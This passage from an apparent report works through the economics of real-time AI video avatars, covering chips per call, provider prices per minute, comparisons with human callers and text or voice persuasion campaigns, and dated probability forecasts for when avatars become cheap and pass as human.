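Generating the video in small pieces shortens the wait for the first frames but leaves less time for each piece. Runway (2026) reports that its avatar service, which runs at 24 frames per second, has 167 milliseconds for every four frames. The diffusion model takes 151 milliseconds to generate them in compressed form, and a decoder takes another 119 to turn them into pictures. In sequence, the two steps would take 270 milliseconds and the video would fall behind. Runway runs the decoder on a separate chip, so it can decode one group of frames while the model generates the next.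 A new group then comes out every 151 milliseconds, just within the limit.

Each group still needs both jobs, so by this arithmetic it takes about 270 milliseconds to process. Overlapping the jobs kept the frame rate up but did not make the first frame arrive sooner.

AVTR-1 also keeps up with real time on some chips but not others. On Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre chip, it produces 200 milliseconds of video in 71 milliseconds, with the first frame ready after 42. On the RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer card, the same work takes 162 milliseconds and the first frame 99. On the L4, a cheaper data-centre chip, the work takes 202 milliseconds, so the avatar falls 2 milliseconds further behind with every 200 milliseconds of video and the call eventually stutters.

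### The hardware behind current systems

Vidu S1 produces 42 frames per second at 960 by 540 pixels on consumer RTX 5090 cards. Zhang and colleagues split the work across several cards, though the paper's summary could give the impression that one is enough. They don't say how many they used, so nobody can work out the exact cost from the paper. At 25 frames per second per call, 42 frames would cover 1.7 calls, so in practice the system serves one call and the spare capacity is hard to sell.

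Wan-Streamer gives a rough idea of how much more hardware a sharper picture needs. Version 0.2 draws about 3.7 times as many pixels as the first version with no added delay, which Huang and colleagues achieved by adding chips. The first version ran on two chips, one to follow the conversation and one to generate the sound and video. In v0.2, a group of chips shares the generating. Huang and colleagues don't give the size of the group, but it must be at least two, which makes at least three chips per call. If the computing grew in proportion to the pixels, the group would have about four chips, which makes about five per call.

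### From chip prices to cost per minute

The cost of drawing the face follows from four numbers:

cost per minute = chip price per hour ÷ 60 ÷ calls per chip ÷ share of time in use

If a chip rents for $2 an hour, handles one call at a time and is idle half the time, a minute of video costs 6.7 cents ($2 ÷ 60 ÷ 0.5). If the same chip could handle two calls at once, the cost would be 3.3 cents. A system that needs several chips per call handles only a fraction of a call per chip, such as a quarter for Runway's service.

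The table uses an assumed rate of $2 for every system. Consumer cards usually rent for less, so the figure for Vidu S1 is probably too high.

| System | Picture | Chips per call | Cost per minute, always busy | Cost per minute, half idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTR-1 on an L40S | Animated portrait, 25 frames per second | ½ | 1.7 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Vidu S1 | 960 × 540, up to 42 frames per second | at least 2 | at least 6.7 cents | at least 13.3 cents |
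| Wan-Streamer v0.1 | 192 × 336, 25 frames per second | 2 | 6.7 cents | 13.3 cents |
| Wan-Streamer v0.2 | 640 × 368, 25 frames per second | at least 3 | at least 10 cents | at least 20 cents |
| Runway's service | 720p, 24 frames per second | 4 | 13.3 cents | 26.7 cents |

Wan-Streamer's chips process the user's speech, compose the reply and generate the voice as well as the video, so it looks expensive for its small picture. The other systems need a separate voice agent for those tasks.

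When one chip does all the work, it can only carry a whole number of calls. The L40S runs AVTR-1 at 2.8 times the required speed, so it can carry two calls with some capacity left over. The L4 runs it at 0.99 times the required speed, so it can't carry even one. A chip about 1% faster could, which means small improvements in software can lower the cost in jumps.

How much of the time a chip is in use depends mainly on when people call. A campaign that phones voters in the evening pays for chips that sit idle in the morning, unless it rents them by the hour or shares them with other customers. AVTR-1 makes sharing easier than most systems do. The data it keeps about a call takes up only about 0.64 megabytes, and its server can pass that data along with each request, so any free chip could in principle render the next fifth of a second of video.

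The formula can be checked against Runway's avatar service, which its help page lists at 20 cents a minute. At $2 per chip-hour, the service's four chips cost 13.3 cents a minute even if they are always in use, so they would have to be busy two thirds of the time for the price to cover the video alone, without the voice agent. Runway may rent its chips for less, or it may accept a thin margin or a loss to win customers. A list price can therefore be lower than the cost of producing the call, and it can go up.

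### Voice, language and network

Most providers sell the face and the voice agent separately, which makes it possible to price the agent. LemonSlice's *Pricing that grows with you* adds 9 cents a minute for speech recognition, the language model and the synthetic voice. HeyGen's *Introducing LiveAvatar* lists 20 cents a minute for Full mode, which includes the whole conversation, and 10 cents for Lite mode, which supplies only the face. The difference implies a price of 10 cents a minute for the voice agent, close to LemonSlice's 9 cents.

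The language model accounts for very little of this. LiveKit, which resells models to builders of voice agents, charges 50 cents per million tokens read and $3 per million written for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A 14-minute call has about 32 exchanges if each takes 26 seconds. The model rereads its instructions and the conversation so far at every exchange. Over the whole call, it reads perhaps 75,000 tokens and writes fewer than 2,000. That comes to about 4 cents, or 0.3 cents a minute. Most of the 9 or 10 cents a minute must pay for speech and the provider's margin.

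The network is cheap too. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists 0.2 cents a minute for each participant with video and 0.05 cents for audio alone, so a video call costs 0.4 cents a minute if the avatar counts as a participant. BlogGeek.me's *The Real Cost of Real-Time* also puts a basic video minute at 0.4 cents, and says 1080p can double the cost.

Primas says that the face now costs about as much as a voice model. LemonSlice's own prices support this only for large customers. A small customer pays 22 cents for each extra minute of the face, more than twice the price of the voice agent, while the lowest high-volume rate is 4.8 cents, about half the price of the voice agent. If the operator uses a Gaussian face at under a cent a minute, the voice agent makes up about nine tenths of the bill, so free rendering would save almost nothing.

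### What providers charge in late 2026

Tavus includes everything in its rate. Anam's *Real-time AI avatar pricing* includes voice cloning in every plan. Radia and Radia write in *Keyframe Labs* that their start-up supplies faces for the customer's own agent at 6 cents a minute. Verda, which rents chips to Simli, puts Simli's price below 1 cent a minute and market rates at 5 to 20 cents or more. Kamath gives Simli's rate as 0.9 cents.

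| Provider | What the rate covers | Small customer, per minute | Larger customer, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavus | Face and voice agent | 35 cents | 26 cents |
| HeyGen, Full mode | Face and voice agent | 25 cents | 20 cents |
| Runway | Face and voice agent | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| LemonSlice, hosted | Face and voice agent | 31 cents | from about 14 cents |
| Anam | Face, with voice cloning | 16 cents | 11 cents, or from 4 cents by contract |
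| HeyGen, Lite mode | Face | 13 cents | 10 cents |
| Keyframe Labs | Face | 6 cents | not listed |
| Simli | Face | 0.9 cents | not listed |

The rates for Tavus, Anam and LemonSlice apply to extra minutes, after the customer has used up a monthly allowance that often costs more per minute. Anam's smallest plan gives 50 minutes for $12, or 24 cents a minute, then charges 16 cents for each extra minute. Tavus bills at least 30 seconds per call, so a call that ends at once costs about 13 cents at its 26-cent rate.

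Providers also charge for silence. Anam bills for the whole session, whoever is talking, and LemonSlice bills idle time like any other time. A slow avatar therefore costs more for the same conversation. If the avatar answers after 3 seconds instead of 0.5, a 26-second exchange takes 28.5 seconds and costs about 10% more.

For a large campaign, the limit on simultaneous calls may matter more than the price, as Kamath argues. Tavus's largest standard plan allows 15 calls at once. At 12 hours a day, a million ten-minute calls would take about two and a half years on that plan. Finishing them within a month would take about 460 simultaneous calls on average, and more at busy times. LemonSlice offers more than 1,000 and Anam an unlimited number, but only under individually negotiated contracts, so a salesperson can ask what the calls are for.

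### How prices have moved

The price of a complete call at the top of the market has fallen slowly. According to Kamath's figures for August 2026, Tavus cost 59 cents a minute on its $59 plan and 32 cents on its $397 plan. By December 1 the $59 plan included 175 minutes instead of 100, which lowered its price to 34 cents a minute, while the $397 plan cost 31 cents. Tavus had also replaced its models with newer versions by then, so customers got a better avatar for slightly less money. Anam's cheapest plan cost about 18 cents a minute in August and 12.5 cents in late October.

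HeyGen's price hardly changed. Sacra's *HeyGen Margins Depend on Infrastructure* describes a different credit scheme, with 100 credits for $99 and five minutes of live avatar per credit, which also comes to about 20 cents a minute. Sacra notes that HeyGen pays its voice and language model suppliers by usage, which limits how far it can cut its price without losing money.

The comparison that covers the longest period is for voice. When OpenAI opened its Realtime voice interface to developers in October 2024, it charged about 6 cents for each minute of speech the model heard and 24 cents for each minute it spoke. A call in which the model talked 60% of the time cost about 17 cents a minute, before any charge for rereading earlier turns. Two years later, LemonSlice's 9 cents is a little over half of that.

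The bigger change is among the cheapest providers, with Simli and SpatialReal now charging about a cent a minute for a face. That doesn't make Tavus cheaper, and the faces are different products. A forecaster who tracks the lowest price will therefore see a collapse, even though the price of the most convincing face will decline only gently. Primas also expects part of the savings to go into higher resolution, as the extra chips in Wan-Streamer v0.2 did, so cheaper computing won't necessarily make calls cheaper.

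### What a human caller costs

The same formula works for human callers, who handle one conversation at a time and spend a large part of the shift on unanswered calls, breaks and notes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of customer service representatives at a little over $20 an hour in 2024. At $20 an hour, with half the shift spent in conversation, a minute of talk costs 67 cents, about twice Tavus's highest rate and more than three times HeyGen's. This leaves out payroll taxes, managers and office space.

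The avatar's cost advantage shrinks where wages are low. A caller on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour costs 24 cents per minute of talk, which is less than a small customer pays Tavus. At $3 an hour, an invented figure for a poorer country, a caller would cost 10 cents, about the same as the cheapest complete avatar. Such callers have existed for decades, so cheap live conversation isn't new. But an operator can add or remove a thousand avatars overnight, and each one can speak the listener's language and draw on the facts about tram fares.

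### A 14-minute conversation in text, voice and video

In the large UK persuasion experiments, the models wrote about 1,900 words in 14 minutes. Including the instructions and the rereading, that is roughly 17,000 tokens read and 2,500 written. At LiveKit's prices, this costs a third of a cent with the open model GPT OSS 120B, 1.6 cents with Gemini 3 Flash and 11 cents with Gemini 3 Pro. A model that reasons at length before each reply would cost several times more, because providers charge for the reasoning too.

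| Medium | Basis | Per minute | 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1 cents | $0.02 |
| Voice | LemonSlice's rate for the voice agent, plus network | 9.1 cents | $1.27 |
| Video, cheapest face | As for voice, plus Simli's face and video network | 10.3 cents | $1.44 |
| Video, middle of the market | HeyGen Full mode | 20 cents | $2.80 |
| Video, top of the market | Tavus, small customer | 35 cents | $4.90 |
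| Human caller | $20 an hour, half the shift talking | 67 cents | $9.33 |

Moving from text to voice multiplies the cost by more than 60. Adding a cheap face to the voice costs another 17 cents per conversation. An operator who has already decided to use voice can therefore add a face for very little, but the difference in cost between text and a video call is much larger.

### When video pays

Counting only the conversation, video has no chance against text. A $2.80 call would have to change minds 140 times as much as a 2-cent chat. But the operator first has to get someone to talk, through advertisements, messages or calls that go unanswered, and that cost is much the same for every medium. Call it R, the cost of recruiting one person who actually takes part. Video is the better buy only if

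effect of video ÷ effect of text > (R + cost of video) ÷ (R + cost of text)

The same rule compares video with voice. The table shows how many times more persuasive the dearer option has to be.

| Cost of recruiting one person | $2.80 video against text | $2.80 video against voice | $1.44 video against voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 times | 2.2 times | 1.13 times |
| $1 | 3.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.07 times |
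| $10 | 1.28 times | 1.14 times | 1.02 times |
| $50 | 1.06 times | 1.03 times | 1.003 times |

The price of the medium matters less as the cost of finding each listener rises. A charity that messages its own supporters recruits them almost for free, so it should use text. If a campaign spends $50 to reach one undecided voter, it can afford almost any avatar that persuades slightly better than text.

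For policy arguments, though, the persuasion experiments gave a rough estimate of 12.3 points for an avatar that answers quickly and 13.9 for typed chat. At a recruiting cost of $10, the middle-priced video call would need about 17.8 points to be as cost-effective as text. The face and voice would have to add the other 5.5 points, and no experiment has shown that they can. Video may do better than text in selling, but the MIT shopping experiment that suggests this compared its avatars with a weak chatbot.

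Video could also be more cost-effective than text if it got more people to talk. Suppose each invitation costs 5 cents and 2% of people accept a typed chat. Recruiting one person then costs $2.50, and the total cost, including recruiting, is about 18 cents per point of opinion change. An avatar with an effect of 12.3 points matches that only if its total cost is $2.23 or less. The $2.80 call is too expensive even if everybody accepts. The $1.44 call leaves 79 cents for recruiting, so just over 6% of people would have to accept, three times the rate for text. A customer quoted on Anam's price page reports that people engage with video personas much longer than with text or voice, but longer calls would also cost more.

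Video is easiest to justify when a cheap synthetic face is added to a call that would have been spoken anyway. At a recruiting cost of $10, the face has to increase the persuasive effect by about 1.5%, or roughly 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, to cover its cost. No experiment of a practical size could detect a gain that small, so the operator would have to judge the face by outcomes that are easier to count, such as how many people accept the call and how many stay on the line.

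## Write the forecast and set its dates

A forecast needs a date, a probability, and conditions that a stranger could check. Without them, nobody can score a prediction such as "cheap, convincing AI video calls are coming soon".

### Turn the claim into a question that someone can resolve

The Manifold market on a convincing video call before July 2025 was a good attempt. Besides the conditions on length and resolution, it required lip sync good enough that the median American, paying little attention, wouldn't notice the flaws. The conversation had to be at least as good as GPT-4o's, and the product had to be available to Americans for under $100. The delay could be slightly longer than in ordinary conversation, but no more inconvenient than on a video call over a spotty connection.

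The creator resolved the market to NO on 3 July 2025, after searching with OpenAI's o3 model and finding nothing better than Simli. The creator judged that Simli met the requirements for video resolution and delay, and probably for conversation, but failed on lip sync and lifelike audio. Delay therefore did not decide the outcome. A comment posted about eight months before the deadline described HeyGen's delay as acceptable, though another described Tavus's as too long.

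The creator waited a day or two for traders to object, which is good practice, but the result still depended on one person's searching and listening. The table turns the same idea into conditions that two testers would judge alike, with a deadline of 31 December 2027.

| Element | Manifold's condition | Tighter condition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 5 minutes | A 10-minute call without a restart |
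| Picture | 720p or better | 720p at 24 frames per second, as the caller receives it |
| Delay | Roughly that of a call on a spotty connection | Median of 1 second at most and 95th percentile of 3 seconds at most, from the caller's last sound to the avatar's first sustained sound, timed on the caller's device over 300 turns |
| Turn-taking | None | The avatar starts talking in at most 10% of mid-turn pauses and answers at least 90% of finished turns within 3 seconds |
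| Judge | The market's creator | 600 callers, half of them assigned at random to the avatar and half to a real person. The avatar's pass rate must reach 80% of the real people's |
| Price | Under $100 for access | A complete call, including the voice agent, for 10 cents a minute or less at a published price |
| Availability | Open to Americans | Any adult can sign up without negotiating a contract |

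Callers in the test would know beforehand that they might meet a person or a machine, and would give their verdict before anyone told them which. Barrington and colleagues paid $5 per participant, so 600 callers would cost about $3,000, plus wages for the people who take half of the calls. Whoever writes the question should pay for the test in advance. Otherwise the question may resolve to NO only because nobody ran the test.

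Manifold's rules also excluded deepfakes, meaning altered footage of real people. That exclusion is worth keeping because someone who wears another person's face through live software still answers with a human's timing, so the call provides no evidence about avatars.

Persuasion needs a separate question because none of these conditions measures it. A suitable wording is "Will a randomised experiment published before 2028 find that a live photographic avatar changes people's opinions more than the same model does by voice alone?"

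### How earlier forecasts did

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In May 2025, Manifold traders gave the video-call question a 23% chance, which scores 0.05. They did much worse on speech. Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, predicted at the end of 2024 that an AI system would pass a "Turing test for speech" during 2025. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* gave that a 76% chance. It resolved to NO in December, for a score of 0.58. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) conceded that latency was still a problem and that voice models had trouble with turn-taking and interruptions and sounded too polished.

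The Manifold market's rule was to accept whatever grade Toews gave his own forecast. Toews wrote in the original text, which Manifold reproduces, that latency had to fall to near zero to match talking with a person. People on Zoom take about half a second to respond, so they would fail that condition.

*Wait, is this video for real?* was a 2025 question from the forecasting site Metaculus and the Vox team Future Perfect. The community forecast in their *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* was 63%, and the answer was No, so the forecast scores 0.40.

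All three questions resolved to no, against an average forecast of 54%. Three related questions are too few to prove a bias, but the forecasters seem to have been right about the direction and too early. In November 2026, about 16 months after Manifold's deadline, the Seattle company Nuance Labs opened its avatar Emma to the public. Emma would probably meet most of the conditions that Simli failed.

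Two well-known predictions can't be scored because they had no date. Barrington and colleagues recall that Zoom's Eric Yuan said in 2024 that AI clones would join meetings on people's behalf. When an analyst complimented the prerecorded clone at the 2025 earnings call, Yuan replied that the next call would be "much better". Barrington and colleagues consider Yuan right from a technical perspective, since companies now sell avatars that can hold a conversation. That judgment is generous, because a stand-in also has to know what the absent person would say and agree to, and a more realistic face doesn't provide that knowledge.

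Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The prediction looks right for typed conversation, where models have out-persuaded elite debaters. But "superhuman" has no fixed threshold. A model might beat canvassers, then debaters, and still lose to a friend the listener has trusted for 20 years. The typed results are also no evidence for avatars, because those models had no voice or face.

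### Forecasts made for 2026 and later

In an article published just before 2026 began (Fortune, 2025), the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu expected that entire video-call participants would be synthesised in real time during the year, and that scammers would use responsive avatars instead of fixed videos. The first prediction came true, but the second is harder to assess. The German research organisation Fraunhofer reports more than 1,200 cases of video fraud in Singapore in the first quarter of 2026. It also describes a finance chief there who transferred about $500,000 after a Zoom call in 2025 in which every other participant was fake. Neither the count nor this case establishes that the fakes could hold a conversation.

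Some insiders' forecasts were too cautious. Earlier in 2026, Primas of LemonSlice predicted that end-to-end models, which generate the avatar's video and sound from the caller's, would reach the market within two or three years. Primas also did not expect LemonSlice to pass its own planned human-likeness test that year. Within months, Tavus had shown Griffin, a video-to-video model, to selected testers, and Nuance Labs had opened a developer beta of Nuplex, the model behind Emma.

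After Emma's launch, Fox (2026), in *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike*, suggested that video chatbots could become virtually indistinguishable from real people as early as 2027. This forecast gives a date but doesn't specify who would judge the chatbots or for how long.

In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median date of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Forecasters also gave an 85% chance on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which concerns a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Neither question tests a live face, though both use determined interrogators, who are harder to fool than someone answering a video call. Both numbers are also out of date after another year of progress.

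In March 2026, traders gave a 68% chance on Manifold's market *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* The market's creator will look for any detection method that wrongly clears fewer than 15% of fakes and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of real videos. Detectors and callers can disagree widely. In Barrington and colleagues' recordings, the best video detector was wrong about a third of the time and the best audio detector 23% of the time, while four in five callers said they had noticed the deepfake within ten seconds. The best detector overall used only the transcript and was wrong 8% of the time.

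### Extrapolate the price

If a price falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a target is

years to target = ln(price now ÷ target) ÷ ln(yearly fall factor)

A factor of 3 means a minute costs a third as much after a year. Keyframe Labs now charges about 6 cents a minute for a synthetic face. A price of 6 cents would reach 1 cent in 1.6 years if it fell 3-fold each year, and in 0.7 years if it fell 13-fold each year.

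The 13-fold figure is the research group Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling for language models, not video. Reaching an old score gets cheaper partly because newer, smaller models can match it. But people buying avatar calls usually want current visual quality, not an older standard at a lower price.

Prices for live conversation have fallen far more slowly. The price of a voice agent has dropped from about 17 cents a minute in October 2024 to 9 cents, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. The table applies all three rates.

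| From and to, per minute | 1.4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only, 6 cents to 1 cent | 5.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| The same, with 0.4 cents of network cost that never falls | 6.6 years | 2.0 years | 0.9 years |
| Complete call, 20 cents to 10 | 2.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| Complete call, 35 cents to 10 | 3.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |

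To allow for a fixed cost, the forecaster subtracts it from both the current price and the target before using the formula. For the 6-cent face, subtracting the 0.4-cent network cost leaves a fall from 5.6 cents to 0.6. The correction hardly matters for a 10-cent target, but a target below 0.4 cents can't be met until the network gets cheaper too.

The parts of a call can also get cheaper at different rates. For example, a call might cost 9 cents for the voice agent, 6 cents for the face and 0.4 cents for the network. If the voice cost falls 1.4-fold a year and the face cost falls 3-fold, the call reaches 5 cents in about 2.3 years. Even if the face were free from today, that would take 2.0 years. A forecaster who tracks only rendering costs will therefore expect cheap calls too soon.

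A shortage of graphics chips would slow the fall in cost further. If better software cuts the computing per call 3-fold in a year while the rent for a chip rises 30%, the cost falls only 2.3-fold, and the 6-cent face takes 2.1 years instead of 1.6 to reach 1 cent. But Primas thinks that replacing diffusion with token-based generation, which works more like a language model, could make video substantially cheaper. That would be a sudden drop, which a smooth curve can't predict.

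A few months of prices are a poor basis for estimating the fall factor. Between August and December 2026, Tavus's price per minute fell at an annualized rate of 5-fold on its $59 plan but only 1.1-fold on its $397 plan. Neither rate is a good guide to 2027.

### Estimate each condition separately

Some of the tighter conditions already hold. Anyone can talk to Emma, and developers can build on Nuplex. Fox reports that Nuance Labs counted more than a million conversations and 100,000 hours by 23 November, two weeks after the launch. That is about six minutes per conversation and an average of about 300 calls at once. The total, six million minutes, is more than half of what a million ten-minute calls would need. Scale is therefore no longer a technical obstacle, at least for a company willing to pay for it.

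Those callers were curious about Emma, though, which doesn't mean they would agree to hear about a tram line. In *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (Skinner, 2026), Courtney Goffney, the actress whose likeness Emma uses, chooses as her favourite clip one in which a man asks Emma to sing a rap verse. Large companies can also buy avatars from bigger suppliers such as Google, which has offered its Live Avatar to enterprise accounts since September, according to Slashdot's *How Believable is Google's New 'Live Avatar' Capability?* (2026).

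HeyGen and Runway list complete calls at 20 cents a minute, while the cheapest voice agent and face, bought separately, come to just over 10 cents. For the forecast to come true, one provider has to halve its published price in 13 months. A 75% chance of that by the end of 2027 seems reasonable.

**Delay.** Some voice models already start speaking about half a second after a turn ends, so a median of 1 second should be easy to reach. The 95th percentile is harder because a question that needs a search can take several seconds. The estimate is 80%.

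**Turn-taking.** Most systems still have to choose between answering quickly and not cutting people off by mistake. The best sign of change is in Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), which treats reply speed as a product decision and compares each system's reply timing with people's. On 1,785 questions from the company's recordings of real conversations, Nuplex's timing overlapped human timing by 89%, compared with 35% for the next closest system.

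The overlap compares the spread of a system's response times with the human spread. It doesn't show whether each answer comes at the right moment, because a system could match the human spread while answering easy questions late and hard ones early. It also covers questions, which oblige the other person to answer, and leaves out pauses in the middle of a caller's turn. The 65% probability reflects these limits.

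**Passing as human.** Tavus' *Griffin* reports a 48% pass rate in one-minute calls, but ten minutes is a harder test. In Barrington and colleagues' study, seven of the nine callers who had not recognised the avatar after a minute said they recognised it later. Nine people are far too few for a reliable rate, but if the same share applied to Griffin, its pass rate would fall from 48% to about 11% by the end of a ten-minute call. In typed conversations, by contrast, UC San Diego reports that models passed at both five and 15 minutes.

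Limited availability could hold this condition back more than engineering does. Tavus still restricts access to Griffin and has not announced a timetable or price for the full version, according to *新AI模型Griffin-Lite在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The estimate for this condition is 50%.

Live avatars very probably persuade people compared with no conversation at all, since typed and spoken AI models both do, but that doesn't show a face adds anything to the voice. If a face adds 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference, after adjusting for their initial ratings. The chance that somebody publishes an experiment detecting an added effect before 2028 is perhaps 20% for policy opinions, and higher for sales.

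### Why multiplying gives too low a number

The first four conditions have causes in common. One end-to-end model can improve delay, turn-taking and human likeness together, and a good year for AI research helps all four. Multiplying their estimates gives about 0.20 (0.75 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.50), but this assumes the conditions are independent.

Suppose 2027 is equally likely to be a fast year or a slow one. In a fast year, the chances of meeting the price, delay, turn-taking and passing conditions are 90%, 95%, 90% and 80%. In a slow year, they are 60%, 65%, 40% and 20%. These average to the four estimates above. The chance of meeting all four conditions is 62% in a fast year and 3% in a slow one, which averages to 32%, compared with the 20% we would get by multiplying the four estimates. The same method gives the later dates.

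| Condition | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Delay | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Turn-taking | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Passing as human | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| All four, multiplied | 20% | 45% | 72% |
| All four, with shared causes | 32% | 53% | 74% |

The individual estimates are judgments, and another forecaster could easily differ by 15 points on any of them. The correction for shared causes also raises the forecast too much, because a single product has to meet every condition. Griffin may be the most convincing avatar and Simli is among the cheapest, but that doesn't give us one product that is both convincing and cheap. Taking off a few points for this leaves about 30% by the end of 2027 and about 50% by the end of 2028.

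Dropping the delay condition from the question would raise the 2027 figure only from 32% to 35%, while dropping the pass rate would raise it to 46%. Delay is a weak constraint on the date, and the requirement to pass as human is the strongest of the four.

A campaign that argues about policy doesn't need to wait for that date, because its avatar doesn't have to pass as human and the price per minute can be small compared with the cost of recruiting a listener. The technical requirements for such a campaign were probably already met by late 2026. The end of 2028 is a better estimate for uses in which the caller has to believe the person on the screen is real.

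### Signs that should move the forecast

News about one condition should also change the estimates for the others. On the figures above, if a public avatar met the delay condition tomorrow, the forecast for the end of 2027 would rise from 32% to 40%. Meeting the price condition would raise it to 43%, turn-taking to 50%, and passing as human to 65%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore follow blind tests before anything else. Other signs are worth watching:

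- Tavus opens Griffin to ordinary customers, or a rival releases something as convincing without restrictions. This would raise the forecast at once.
- The price of voice agents starts to fall 3-fold a year, like the cheapest faces, instead of 1.4-fold.
- A campaign or company publishes how many people accept an avatar call and how many hang up. No estimate of persuasion at scale is worth much without these numbers.
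- Pass rates for the same avatar fall from one year to the next. That would mean that the public is learning to spot avatars, and it would push the date back.
- Providers enforce disclosure on every call. An avatar that announces itself can still argue for a tram line, but it can't pass as human, however good it is.
- Chip rents rise for several months in a row, or a provider raises its price per minute.

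### Errors to look for in other people's forecasts

Many forecasts start from a supplier's best number. Tavus advertises a delay of under 600 milliseconds between one speaker's utterance and the next. It also gives 134 milliseconds for its Phoenix-4.5 face model, but that covers only the step from audio to video. Callers in Barrington and colleagues' study waited 3.79 seconds on average, though those recordings predate Phoenix-4.5, so some of the difference may be progress.

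A median delay of half a second can also hide the late answers that callers remember. The avatars in those calls took about 22 turns each. If 5% of an avatar's answers are badly late and the late ones fall at random, about two thirds of callers will get at least one.

The most serious mistake is to assume that an avatar that passes as human is also persuasive. In the typed experiments, the slowed models seemed more human but changed fewer minds.
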